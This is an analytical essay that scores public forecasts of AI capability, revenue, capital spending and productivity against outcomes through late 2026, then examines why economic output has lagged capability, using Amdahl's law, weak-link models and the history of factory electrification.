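The higher figure doesn't show that progress sped up by that much. The August grading dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where *AI 2027* had been too optimistic. The result also depends on the averaging method. In February the forecasters got 58–66% by averaging whole categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75% or 84%, depending on whether they used the mean or the median, but seven of those predictions were about computing power.

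Slower progress than forecast can't explain all of the scenario's errors. The scenario had China merging its main AI projects under state direction by mid-2026, but the forecasters found no sign of this. It also had the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by early 2026 the forecasters put the lead at two months at most. Their biggest error was expecting the public to care more about AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase.

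Aschenbrenner's record on capability is harder to judge because his most important date, 2027, hasn't arrived. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher by then. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) left that claim open in June 2026 because nobody had shown an AI system doing research on its own from start to finish. That reason already looks dated, since AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem three months later, though proving a mathematical result isn't the same job as doing AI research.

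The same scorecard marks one of Aschenbrenner's predictions wrong. He expected models that anyone can download to fall far behind as the leading companies kept their methods secret. By mid-2026, the best downloadable Chinese models were three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. A reader objected that the best models are still proprietary, and the scorecard's author conceded that the prediction was not wrong by a huge margin.

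### What AI companies would sell

Most of the optimists' dated sales figures were too low. The table also includes a Google forecast that Zitron ridiculed.

| Forecast | Predicted | Result | Outcome-to-forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | 1.1 |
| *AI 2027*: leading company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | 1.7 |
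| *AI 2027*: leading company, during 2026 | $55 billion | $81 billion in October | 1.5 so far |
| Aschenbrenner: mid-2026 | $100 billion | About $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic in July | 1.0 |
| Google: users of its Gemini chatbot, end of 2025 | 500 million | 750 million | 1.5 |

*AI 2027* predicted faster capability progress and slower revenue growth than actually occurred. A critic cited a score of 80% for its revenue forecasts, but a commenter on Second Thoughts, apparently one of the scenario's forecasters, replied that this figure averaged revenue with company valuations. Revenue alone was ahead of the scenario. Valuations lagged behind it, and the first $500 billion company arrived in October 2025 instead of June, as the scenario had predicted.

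Aschenbrenner's forecast looks exact only if it covered the leading developers together. If he meant a single company, it was too high by about half, because Anthropic was still at about $65 billion in September.

Two evaluations marked Leopold Aschenbrenner down too early. *How did Leopold do* (2026), which Jamie Harris produced in March largely with Claude, called revenue his "clearest miss" because the highest figure it found was $60 billion. A reader pointed out that the first quarter wasn't over. The June scorecard also judged him well behind, but it used a figure of $19–20 billion for Anthropic, which had reached $47 billion by the end of May. The AI Digest forecasters had made the same mistake of relying on outdated figures.

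Zitron's sales forecasts were poor. He wrote that Google's target for Gemini was "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired". In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Luu shows that Meta's revenue then grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Alphabet's grew 15% and 23% over the same periods, and Microsoft's 17% and 18%.

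Zitron's argument changed as sales rose. The Argument finds that in 2024 and 2025 he mainly said businesses weren't using AI, but in 2026 he mostly alleged fraud. He suggested that OpenAI was counting free usage as revenue, though he admitted he had no proof. He also doubted that Anthropic's monthly revenue could have grown from $700 million in December 2025 to more than $2.3 billion in April. Anthropic has since reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, or about $5.7 billion a month, in a filing where false figures would expose it to prosecution.

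Vanity Fair asked Zitron one question about his wrong predictions since 2024, and he answered that he had learned a lot in those two years, according to Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*. In the same interview he said that without the financial excess, language models were "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry". OpenAI and Anthropic alone now have sales at an annual rate of more than four times that. He could reply that most of those sales come from the excess, but he hasn't explained how to measure it.

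The sceptics did much better on profit. Marcus expected profits from AI models in 2025 to be "modest or nonexistent", and Anthropic lost more than $8 billion that year. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Is A Bad Business* (October 2024) predicted that OpenAI would raise money but had "no path to profitability". OpenAI did raise the money. When the article appeared, the company was heading for a $5 billion loss for 2024, and in the third quarter of 2026 alone it had an operating loss of about $10.9 billion.

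The Argument criticises Zitron harshly but says a stronger version of his case could still be right. It cites Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI made money from running GPT-5, but not enough to repay the cost of developing it before a newer model replaced it. The Argument also doubts that coding alone is a big enough market to justify the planned data centres. American software engineers and testers together earn about $250 billion a year, while Wachter and Wachter's assumptions imply that the large cloud companies' new equipment must earn about $330 billion a year. AI companies sell to programmers all over the world, but they can't expect to collect anything close to those programmers' total pay.

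### What companies would spend

Aschenbrenner's most successful forecast was that AI investment worldwide would reach about $500 billion in 2026. The five largest American spenders plan $755 billion of capital spending that year, about $605 billion more than they spent annually before the boom. If all the extra spending is for AI, those five companies alone would exceed his worldwide figure by about 20%.

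Marcus's biggest mistake about money was to question whether OpenAI would get another large funding round, let alone one that valued it at more than $150 billion. In his review of 2024, he admitted that he was "flat out wrong about investors" but wrote that his predictions about the technology had held up.

A year later he predicted that 2025 would be known as the year of "the peak bubble", but said valuations might rise further before they fell. The five companies' capex then roughly doubled in 2026, and Nvidia's share price didn't peak until October of that year. Neither fact contradicts his prediction if valuations could keep rising for any length of time after 2025.

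In *AI Bubble 2027*, Zitron (2025) described what might happen over the next 18 months, to about February 2027, and listed events that he thought would end the boom: Nvidia's growth would slow, funding would run out, OpenAI or Anthropic would collapse, and at least one big technology company would stop its spending. He thought it would be "nigh-on impossible" for either start-up to go public.

With two months left, little of this has happened. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier, both start-ups are still operating, and Anthropic has published a prospectus for a share sale. The sharp falls in AI stocks in November come closest to what he described, but the four largest spenders barely changed their plans.

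### What AI would do to work and output

On 6 January 2025, Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change companies' output (NDTV, *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?*, 2025). The first prediction came true in programming, where Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September. As *AI 2027* had predicted, agents for general chores, such as booking travel, struggled to find users.

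On the available evidence, the second half of Altman's sentence was wrong. Around the end of 2025, 89% of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen no effect on productivity, and the rise in Microsoft engineers' output came only in 2026.

Newport concludes in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that people should stop reacting to such forecasts and look at what AI already does. One of his examples is a claim that AI agents are "capable" of replacing 80% of the staff in a call centre, which doesn't show that any call centre has done so.

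Altman and Marcus can each claim to have been right, even though Altman's forecast and Marcus's warning about unreliable agents seem opposed. Marcus allowed for "very narrow use cases", and one of these, coding, turned out to be worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

Amodei's forecast had clearer numbers. In March 2025 he said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he doesn't specify whose code he meant. The LEAP panellist who called the forecast a dud took it to cover all American coding.

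Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) interpreted Dario Amodei's forecast charitably, as a claim about Anthropic's own code. Seven months after the forecast, Redwood, an AI safety organisation, estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged. The share reached 90% on a minority of teams, and might have been near 90% overall if it included scripts that people run once and throw away.

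Amodei defended the forecast. In September 2025 he put the share at "70, 80, 90%" and said people thought he had been wrong only because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether that meant all the company's code, he said it held on many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood criticises him more for this answer than for the original miss. It reads his forecast as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months, and forecasts made with that confidence should fail about one time in three.

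Redwood guessed that the true wait would be 9 to 15 months. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) had saved Amodei's forecast to mock a year later, but then judged that he "wasn't exactly right" and had mainly oversimplified. This fits Todd's rule of thumb that what AI company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months.

Amodei said in the same talk that programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether a design was secure, and that AI would make them more productive in the meantime. So critics who took 90% of the code to mean 90% of the job were disputing a claim he hadn't made. Redwood thought engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, partly because AI makes it easy to write code that is hardly worth having.

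*AI 2027* was also too optimistic about how much AI would speed up AI research. In the scenario, AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times faster by the end of 2026. In August 2026, one of its forecasters estimated a twofold speed-up for coding alone. The gain for research as a whole would be smaller, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run.

Among the sceptics, Marcus predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of workers in 2025, probably less than 5%, and few if any radiologists. He was right, but a reader of his predictions noted that even 5% would be enormous for a single year. The claim about radiologists was a better test, because Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, had predicted in 2016 that AI would replace them.

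Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, that AI will take decades to transform the economy, fits the evidence so far. AI assists with only about 6% of American work hours, and its effect on national productivity is too small to see. But twenty months is too short to test a claim about decades. They also predicted, without giving a date, that AI would not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. The Forecasting Research Institute has since judged that models probably match superforecasters, so that prediction narrowly holds.

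Sceptics did better on national output, but by less than it appears, because many optimists also expected little change at first. Todd, who thought in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, also wrote that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while". An optimist who expects large effects in 2029 and a sceptic who expects none both predict that the 2026 statistics will show little effect.

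### Which forecasts get a score?

These forecasters are not a fair sample of people who predicted AI's progress. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski's view that the surest way to build a following is to take positions that "leave no room for doubt", so well-known forecasters on both sides tend to be confident ones. Graders also return to an essay like *Situational Awareness* partly because so much of it came true. Two years later, they are less likely to grade equally bold essays from 2024 that failed completely.

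Less famous forecasters can show a different pattern. One, who writes the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, answered the AI Digest survey in December 2024 and was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks but much too pessimistic about revenue. Judging by the famous forecasters alone, one would have expected someone who overrated AI's abilities to overrate its sales too.

A forecast's wording can make it impossible to score. Altman wrote "may", and Zitron wrote that the data-centre company CoreWeave "will die" without saying when. Luu defends Zitron against a Reddit user who said he had wrongly predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a great deal more money, and it raised the money. Luu does not score this prediction, because something similar is true of any company that loses money.

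Graders can only score claims that can already be checked. The two-year scorecard of Aschenbrenner's essay warns that this favours numerical forecasts over strategic arguments. His forecasts of investment and computing power can be graded precisely, but his argument that the US government will have to take charge of AI development, which matters more to the essay, can't be judged until 2027 or 2028.

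Forecasters who grade themselves have a reason to be generous. Admirers of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist from an earlier generation, cite an accuracy of 86% for his predictions, but Luu checked the same predictions and found that 7% were right. Marcus's score of 16 out of 17 is far more defensible, though no independent person chose which 17 predictions to count.

Several of these forecasters also have a financial interest in their forecasts. Altman and Amodei sell the products they make forecasts about, and Zitron sells subscriptions to his newsletter. Aschenbrenner turned his essay into the investment strategy of a hedge fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2026). He therefore has strong reasons both to forecast AI spending correctly and to persuade other investors that his forecasts are correct.

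*AI 2027* gave a revenue figure for a particular month, and its team later listed their own errors. Zitron has called them cowards for using invented company names instead of standing behind their predictions, but he declined to give "a strict timeline" in his reply, *AI Bubble 2027*.

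## Which kinds of indicator were systematically mispredicted?

The famous forecasters' errors depended at least as much on what they were predicting as on whether they were sceptics or optimists. Survey forecasts show a similar pattern. AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern about AI. Epoch AI reports that their median forecast was for 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025. The actual share was about 0.6%, up from roughly 0.4% a year earlier. Firms predicted their own AI use well that year. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption at the end of June matched those plans.

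For revenue and capex, the last column of the table gives the outcome-to-forecast ratio.

| Indicator | Forecasters, and when | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths Olympiad gold by mid-2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance | Achieved | Too low |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest, winter 2024–25 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | LEAP experts, 2025 | 31% | 41% | 10 points too low |
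| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | AI Digest, winter 2024–25 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | AI Digest, winter 2024–25 | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI Digest, winter 2024–25 | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest, winter 2024–25 | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | LEAP experts, 2025 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 | At least 39 points too low |
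| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 | About 28 years too late |
| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | AI Digest, winter 2024–25 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low (1.9) |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | $90 billion | About $131 billion so far | Too low (1.5 so far) |
| Revenue of leading developers, end of 2026 | Todd | $225 billion | About $131 billion so far | Too high (0.6 so far) |
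| Capex of five companies, 2024 | Analysts, January 2024 | $180 billion | $226 billion | Too low (1.3) |
| Capex of five companies, 2025 | Analysts, January 2025 | $271 billion | $381 billion | Too low (1.4) |
| Capex of eight cloud companies, 2026 | TrendForce, October 2025 | $520 billion | About $910 billion expected | Too low (1.6 to 1.75) |
| Six-month growth in share of firms using AI | Firms, autumn 2023 | Over 25% | 14% | Under 1 point too high |
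| Share of firms using AI, mid-2025 | Firms, early 2025 | About 9% | About 9% | About right |
| Share of firms using AI, October 2026 | Firms, spring 2026 | At most 23% | 24.6% | About 2 points too low |
| Work hours assisted by AI, end of 2025 | LEAP experts, 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | 1.7 points too low |
| Share of Anthropic's code written by AI | Amodei, March 2025 | 90% within six months | About half after seven | About 40 points too high |
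| Time programmers take with AI | Economists, 2025 | 39% less | 19% more | Nearly twice the forecast time |
| Points AI adds to yearly productivity growth | McKinsey, 2023 | Up to 3.5 | At most about 1.1 | At least 2.4 points too high so far |
| Public concern, end of 2025 | AI Digest, winter 2024–25 | 2% | 0.6% | 1.4 points too high |

### Capability against the economy, or spending against output?

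Forecasts of test scores, revenue and capex were mostly too low. Forecasts of programmers' speed were too optimistic. The errors therefore don't divide simply between capability and the economy, because revenue and capex are economic indicators but were underpredicted, as test scores were.

AI Digest's respondents look much better on benchmarks than on revenue, but part of that contrast comes from the units. Being 20 points too low sounds mild, while predicting half the true figure sounds terrible. The two can go on one scale by asking how much of the change the median respondent anticipated:

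$$\text{share anticipated} = \frac{\ln(\text{forecast} / \text{start})}{\ln(\text{outcome} / \text{start})}$$

For percentages, the calculation uses the odds. A result of 100% means the forecast was exact, and a lower result means respondents expected too little change.

| AI Digest question | Share of the change anticipated |
|---|---|
| Cybench | 52% |
| Revenue | 66% |
| OSWorld | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 99% |
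| SWE-bench Verified | 144% |
| Public concern | 330–450%, depending on the starting figure |

By this measure, public concern is the outlier. The revenue forecast was better than the one for Cybench and only a little worse than the one for OSWorld. Correcting the outdated starting figures for revenue and Cybench lowers their scores to 59% and 40%, but doesn't change the order.

Separating indicators of spending from indicators of output works better. Analysts underestimated capital spending three years in a row, while economists and programmers greatly overestimated how much time AI would save. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's version of this idea, that models become impressive as fast as people expecting early AGI predict, but useful only as fast as people expecting late AGI predict. It then offers revenue as a possible counterexample, since it grew faster than either group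 expected.

The evidence on output is thin, though. It consists mainly of one trial with 16 programmers and the top of one consultancy's range, which covered every kind of automation. The effects in more modest national forecasts are too small to check. US output grew 2.2% in 2025 while employment grew about 0.1%, a gap of about two points, but The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that the gap has reached that size in nearly a third of years since 1950.

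Forecasters haven't always underestimated spending. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scores forecasts on 69 questions that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' market value, though that could be chance. Most of the questions came due before or soon after ChatGPT's release, and some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that have little to do with AI. So forecasters underestimated benchmark scores both before and during the AI boom, but the evidence that they underestimate spending comes only from the boom.

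### Did forecasters draw straight lines?

The capex forecasts were lower than a straight line would have been, so the popular explanation that people extend exponential growth in a straight line doesn't account for them. The five companies' spending rose by $76 billion in 2024. Another $76 billion would have taken it to $302 billion in 2025, but analysts expected $271 billion. The same dollar increase in 2026 as in 2025 would have meant growth of 41%, but TrendForce first forecast about 24%. Todd does admit to something like straight-line extrapolation with low benchmark scores.

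Many revenue forecasters assumed exponential rather than linear growth but set the rate too low, multiplying revenue by two or three. LEAP's experts, however, overestimated how fast AI-assisted work hours would grow.

A better explanation for the capex errors is that analysts expected fast growth to return to its earlier rate. In late 2025, according to Goldman Sachs, they thought the large cloud companies' yearly capex growth would slow from 75% to 25% by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, the four largest spenders' capex was still up 84% on a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Todd's capability forecasts were too low for the same reason.

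Forecasters would have done better on SWE-bench Verified if they had expected a slowdown. Epoch AI later found that all the models it had run on the test had together solved 87% of the problems. For the 88% forecast to be right, one model would have had to solve more problems than all of those models combined. Caution would also have helped forecasters on public concern, where some respondents predicted more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety fears to alarm people within a year.

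Older forecasts show why people learned to expect slowdowns. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the history of such forecasts and found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the early optimism had failed publicly. Forecasters who expected slowdowns would have been fairly accurate for decades, but their forecasts would have been poor since 2022.

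### Did they lack data?

Epoch AI suggests that respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Lack of data does not seem to be the main cause, because analysts missed capex by more each year even though companies publish it every quarter. Respondents also had polling figures for public concern, but Epoch AI suspects that many simply chose a round number such as 1% or 2%, which is a large relative error when the true figure is 0.6%.

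Firms accurately forecast their own AI use, an indicator with plentiful data, but a forecast of no change did about as well. Their accuracy is therefore weak evidence for Epoch AI's view.

Poor data caused another kind of error by giving forecasters the wrong starting point for revenue and work hours. These errors are the easiest to prevent. They are also weak evidence of how well people judge the future, because the forecasters were wrong about the present.

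### Do a few buyers move faster than millions?

Quantities that a handful of companies control can change much faster than those that depend on separate decisions by millions of people. If one of five equal buyers doubles its spending, the total rises by 20%, but if one of 200,000 firms starts using AI, the change in the adoption rate is too small for a survey to detect.

S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) calls the concentration of AI investment unprecedented, with five companies spending $1.1 trillion in five years. Klein's *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (2026) finds that American business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings is more than double its pre-ChatGPT trend, while investment in software, which firms of every kind buy, has kept to its old pace.

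Capex can change quickly because it is concentrated in a few companies, but that doesn't explain why it rose, since the same companies cut their spending slightly in 2023. Companies can also fall short of their own forecasts, even for goals they are determined to reach. Anthropic had strong reasons to automate its own programming, but doing so took longer than Amodei expected. OpenAI's revenue was recently about $20 billion below its earlier projection, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

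Public and political reactions are at the other extreme. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. He was mostly right about technology, including chatbots becoming agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but mostly wrong about society, where he expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. Nardo argues that such social changes can't be predicted from a graph. The respondents who overestimated public concern did have a graph of it, but they predicted a rise even though the trend was nearly flat.

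### How wide were the ranges?

A forecast with a poor median can still be useful if its range reflects the real uncertainty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt that tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. It reports that scores on tests such as MATH landed far out in the upper tail of what both AI experts and superforecasters had thought likely. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

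AI Digest's respondents gave ranges that were about wide enough on benchmarks but much too narrow on revenue.

Looking at other people's forecasts is one way to widen a range. Murphy and colleagues find that the uncertainty within each LEAP expert's forecast and the disagreement between experts each make up about half of the total variation. If variation here means variance, a range that allows for the other experts being right should be about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's own:

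$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 + 0.5}{0.5}} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$$

That would help against ordinary overconfidence, but not with a forecast like the one for Millennium problems, where nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction.

### How far can the pattern be trusted?

The comparison table makes low forecasts look more common than they are, because a forecast for the end of 2027 can be shown to be too low as soon as AI passes it, but can't be shown to be too high until 2027 is over. Leaving out the six forecasts whose dates haven't arrived removes the two largest misses on capability. Of the other 17, nine were too low, five too high and three about right. Forecasts about test scores or money were still more often too low (seven of ten) than those about use, output and public concern (two of seven).

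Those 17 are far from independent. Eli Lifland helped write both the AI Digest survey and *AI 2027*, the Forecasting Research Institute ran both the 2022 tournament and LEAP, and Todd sits on LEAP's panel. Muehlhauser found the same problem in an older collection of AI forecasts, about 70% of which came from three groups of people. The outcomes are linked too, since failing to foresee coding agents caused a forecaster to get several rows wrong.

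Organisers also choose questions because a topic is in the news, which favours indicators that are already changing. All the capex and revenue errors come from one boom. If spending collapses in 2028, analysts' 2027 forecasts may turn out far too high.

### What should a forecaster do differently?

A forecaster predicting test scores should start from the newest result, check who ran the test, and project the odds of a correct answer instead of the percentage correct. If progress has recently sped up, the forecaster should make one forecast in which the faster pace lasts and another in which it doesn't, and give each a probability. A single number halfway between them may describe neither outcome. Near the top of the scale, the forecaster should also find out how many of the problems at least one model has solved.

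Revenue forecasts should treat each company separately, start from a figure with a stated date, and give a much wider range than feels natural. Todd's $225 billion forecast shows that correcting for past underestimates can go too far.

For capex, forecasters should put less trust in the consensus and in the companies' own guidance. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that analysts expect the large cloud companies to spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion every year to 2030. Yearly growth since 2020 has ranged from −3% to 87%, so four flat years would be unusual. Forecasters should give real weight to totals far above or below the consensus.

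Simple extrapolation works only for adoption. Forecasters can add the recent change to the latest figure, as long as the question's wording stays the same. For depth of use, it helps to check whether researchers have revised the baseline.

A forecast of AI's effect on output should separately estimate how much work AI will affect, how much time it will save on that work, and what people will do with the time saved. Measured trials deserve more weight than users' own estimates, since users in METR's trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A national forecast should also specify in advance what evidence besides the headline growth rate would support it, such as faster growth in the industries that use AI most.

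The current level is the best starting point for forecasting public opinion, and a forecast of a sharp rise needs a specific event to justify it. AI Digest's respondents would have been much more accurate if they had repeated the figure they were given.

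## Why has greater capability not produced matching output?

AI systems now solve open research problems in mathematics, yet their effect on national output is hard to detect. There are five main explanations: some work doesn't get faster, firms need time to reorganise, real jobs differ from test tasks, official statistics miss some benefits, and computing power is scarce. All five are probably true to some degree, but they lead to different forecasts. Output should catch up with capability if firms only need time, but it may stay far behind if some essential work will always need people.

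### Work that AI doesn't speed up

Suppose a team spends half its time writing software and half agreeing with customers on what to build. AI then makes the writing ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 50 hours of discussion and 5 of writing:

$$\frac{100}{50 + 5} \approx 1.82$$

Writing ten times as fast makes the team only 1.82 times as fast overall, because the discussions still take 50 hours. Even if the writing took no time, the team would be only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Atlassian's *How Amdahl's law still applies to modern day AI inefficiencies* applies it to software companies and shows that if AI can speed up only 20% of the work, doing that part instantly makes the whole process just 1.25 times as fast.

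As AI becomes able to do more of the work, the limit on output rises slowly at first and then very quickly. If AI can do 50% of the work instantly, output can at most double. At 80% the limit is 5 times the original output, at 90% it is 10 times and at 95% it is 20 times. Progress on capability can therefore add little to output for years and then add a lot.

Nobody knows where most jobs are on that scale. *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that published estimates of the share of work that must stay human come from studies of how people spend their time now, not of the minimum human time the work requires. The software team may hold long meetings only because mistakes used to take a lot of work to fix.

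Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In their model every task is a "weak link", so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. How far one task can replace another depends on the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0.3, their preferred value, means that when a task becomes 10% cheaper relative to others, the economy uses only about 3% more of it relative to them. If AI did some tasks in unlimited quantities, output would rise by a factor of

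$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

where *s* is the share of national income that now pays for those tasks and σ is the elasticity.

| Tasks that AI does without limit | Share of income | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

These gains differ from those under Amdahl's law because this formula keeps the same people and machines on the remaining tasks, while the software team used the time it saved to start the next project. If all the office workers whom AI replaced moved to other jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the 19% gain would become about 48%. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the gain would probably start near 19% and rise as people retrained.

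The best evidence for weak links comes from computers. In the late 1990s, the share of American business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3%. It has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. Such a fall is expected when the elasticity is below 1, because people don't buy enough extra computing to make up for the lower price. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that someone with a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive.

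AI developers' sales have so far grown several-fold, even as the price of a given level of performance has fallen sharply. This could still fit the weak-links model, since computers' share of income also rose before it fell. But if AI's share keeps rising for many years as its price drops, weak links will look less important.

Jones and Tonetti make two projections. In the first, automation continues at its historical pace across the economy, and annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% and nears 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. American growth is well below 4.2%, so the second projection is already too high.

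Both projections depend on how quickly machines took over tasks in the past, which the two economists estimated by asking ChatGPT's research tool. They call this measurement "heroic". Their estimates imply that productivity has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster on tasks done by machines than on tasks done by people. If the true pace of automation was half the estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

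In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that the model spreads new ideas across all tasks, whereas firms have strong reasons to concentrate on the bottlenecks. If one slow step holds up a billion-dollar factory, many people will try to fix it. The model also has no separate mechanism for AI research that improves AI, or for a growing supply of digital workers. Coey admits that proposing such additions is much easier than building them into a model. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues that does show explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough. The main disagreement is therefore about how soon AI will take over the slowest tasks.

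### Learning to use a new technology

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) explain how a useful technology can make productivity look worse at first. They study general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and computers, which have uses across the economy and keep improving. To benefit from one, a firm has to train its staff, redesign its procedures and try out new products. This work creates something valuable, but national statistics mostly don't count it as investment.

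Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. If the firm moves five of them to working out how to use AI, output falls to $9.5 million. Measured productivity drops by 5%, even though those five people are building something useful. Once the new methods work, the 100 employees produce $11.5 million. Measured productivity is now 21% above its low point, and the dip and rise form a J on a graph. The 21% rise overstates the improvement because the statistics don't include the earlier work as an input.

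Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, counting hidden investment in things like trained staff and better methods, American total factor productivity (TFP) was 11.3% higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017, with software the most important cause. If so, official figures understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. They estimate the hidden investment from share prices, by attributing to it part of a company's market value above its measured assets. During a bubble, overpriced shares could make this estimate too high.

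Firms' unmeasured investment in AI is probably hiding less than a percentage point of growth. Furman's figures imply that the US economy produces about $34 trillion a year, so this investment would have to rise by about $340 billion in a single year to hide one point, before counting any gains from earlier investment. That seems too much when most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

In July 2026, Furman told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, that some firms are losing productivity because they have hired people to explore AI but haven't worked out how to use it. Most firms, he said, have not adopted it on any real scale, and perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained substantially. He expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year as more firms learn to use AI well, but not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

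An invented example shows how these groups could produce a small total now and a larger one later:

| Group | Share of output | Effect now | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenting at a loss | 20% | −2% | +10% |
| Barely using AI | 70% | 0% | +5% |
| Already gaining | 10% | +10% | +10% |
| Whole economy | 100% | +0.6% | +6.5% |

Losses seem to be rarer in practice than in this example. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 89% of executives saw no effect, so at most 11% can have seen a loss. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more sceptical than Furman. He told Yicai that total factor productivity had not driven the productivity gains of 2024 and 2025 and had since fallen, but he said this before the strong third quarter of 2026.

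### How electricity changed factories

Economists often illustrate this kind of delay with factory electrification. In older factories, a steam engine or water wheel turned shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines, so owners had to arrange the machines around the shafts. When owners first added electric motors, many kept part of this system and used each motor to drive a group of machines.

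Electrification saved factories some energy, but they could save much more by reorganising production once each machine had its own motor. Energy was only 0.5–3% of production costs, according to an estimate cited in *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025). With separate motors, firms could build lighter, single-storey factories and put the machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer had to travel back and forth. Handling materials had taken more than 20% of the average factory's wage bill.

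David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, show that productivity growth in American manufacturing rose suddenly as factories electrified. Electricity provided just over 50% of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but in the 1920s it grew by more than 5% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

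Electricity was one of several causes. Factory wages were 50–70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended, so firms had more reason to save labour. Cheaper power and good conditions for investment also helped. Studies cited by Damron attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's TFP growth in manufacturing to electrification.

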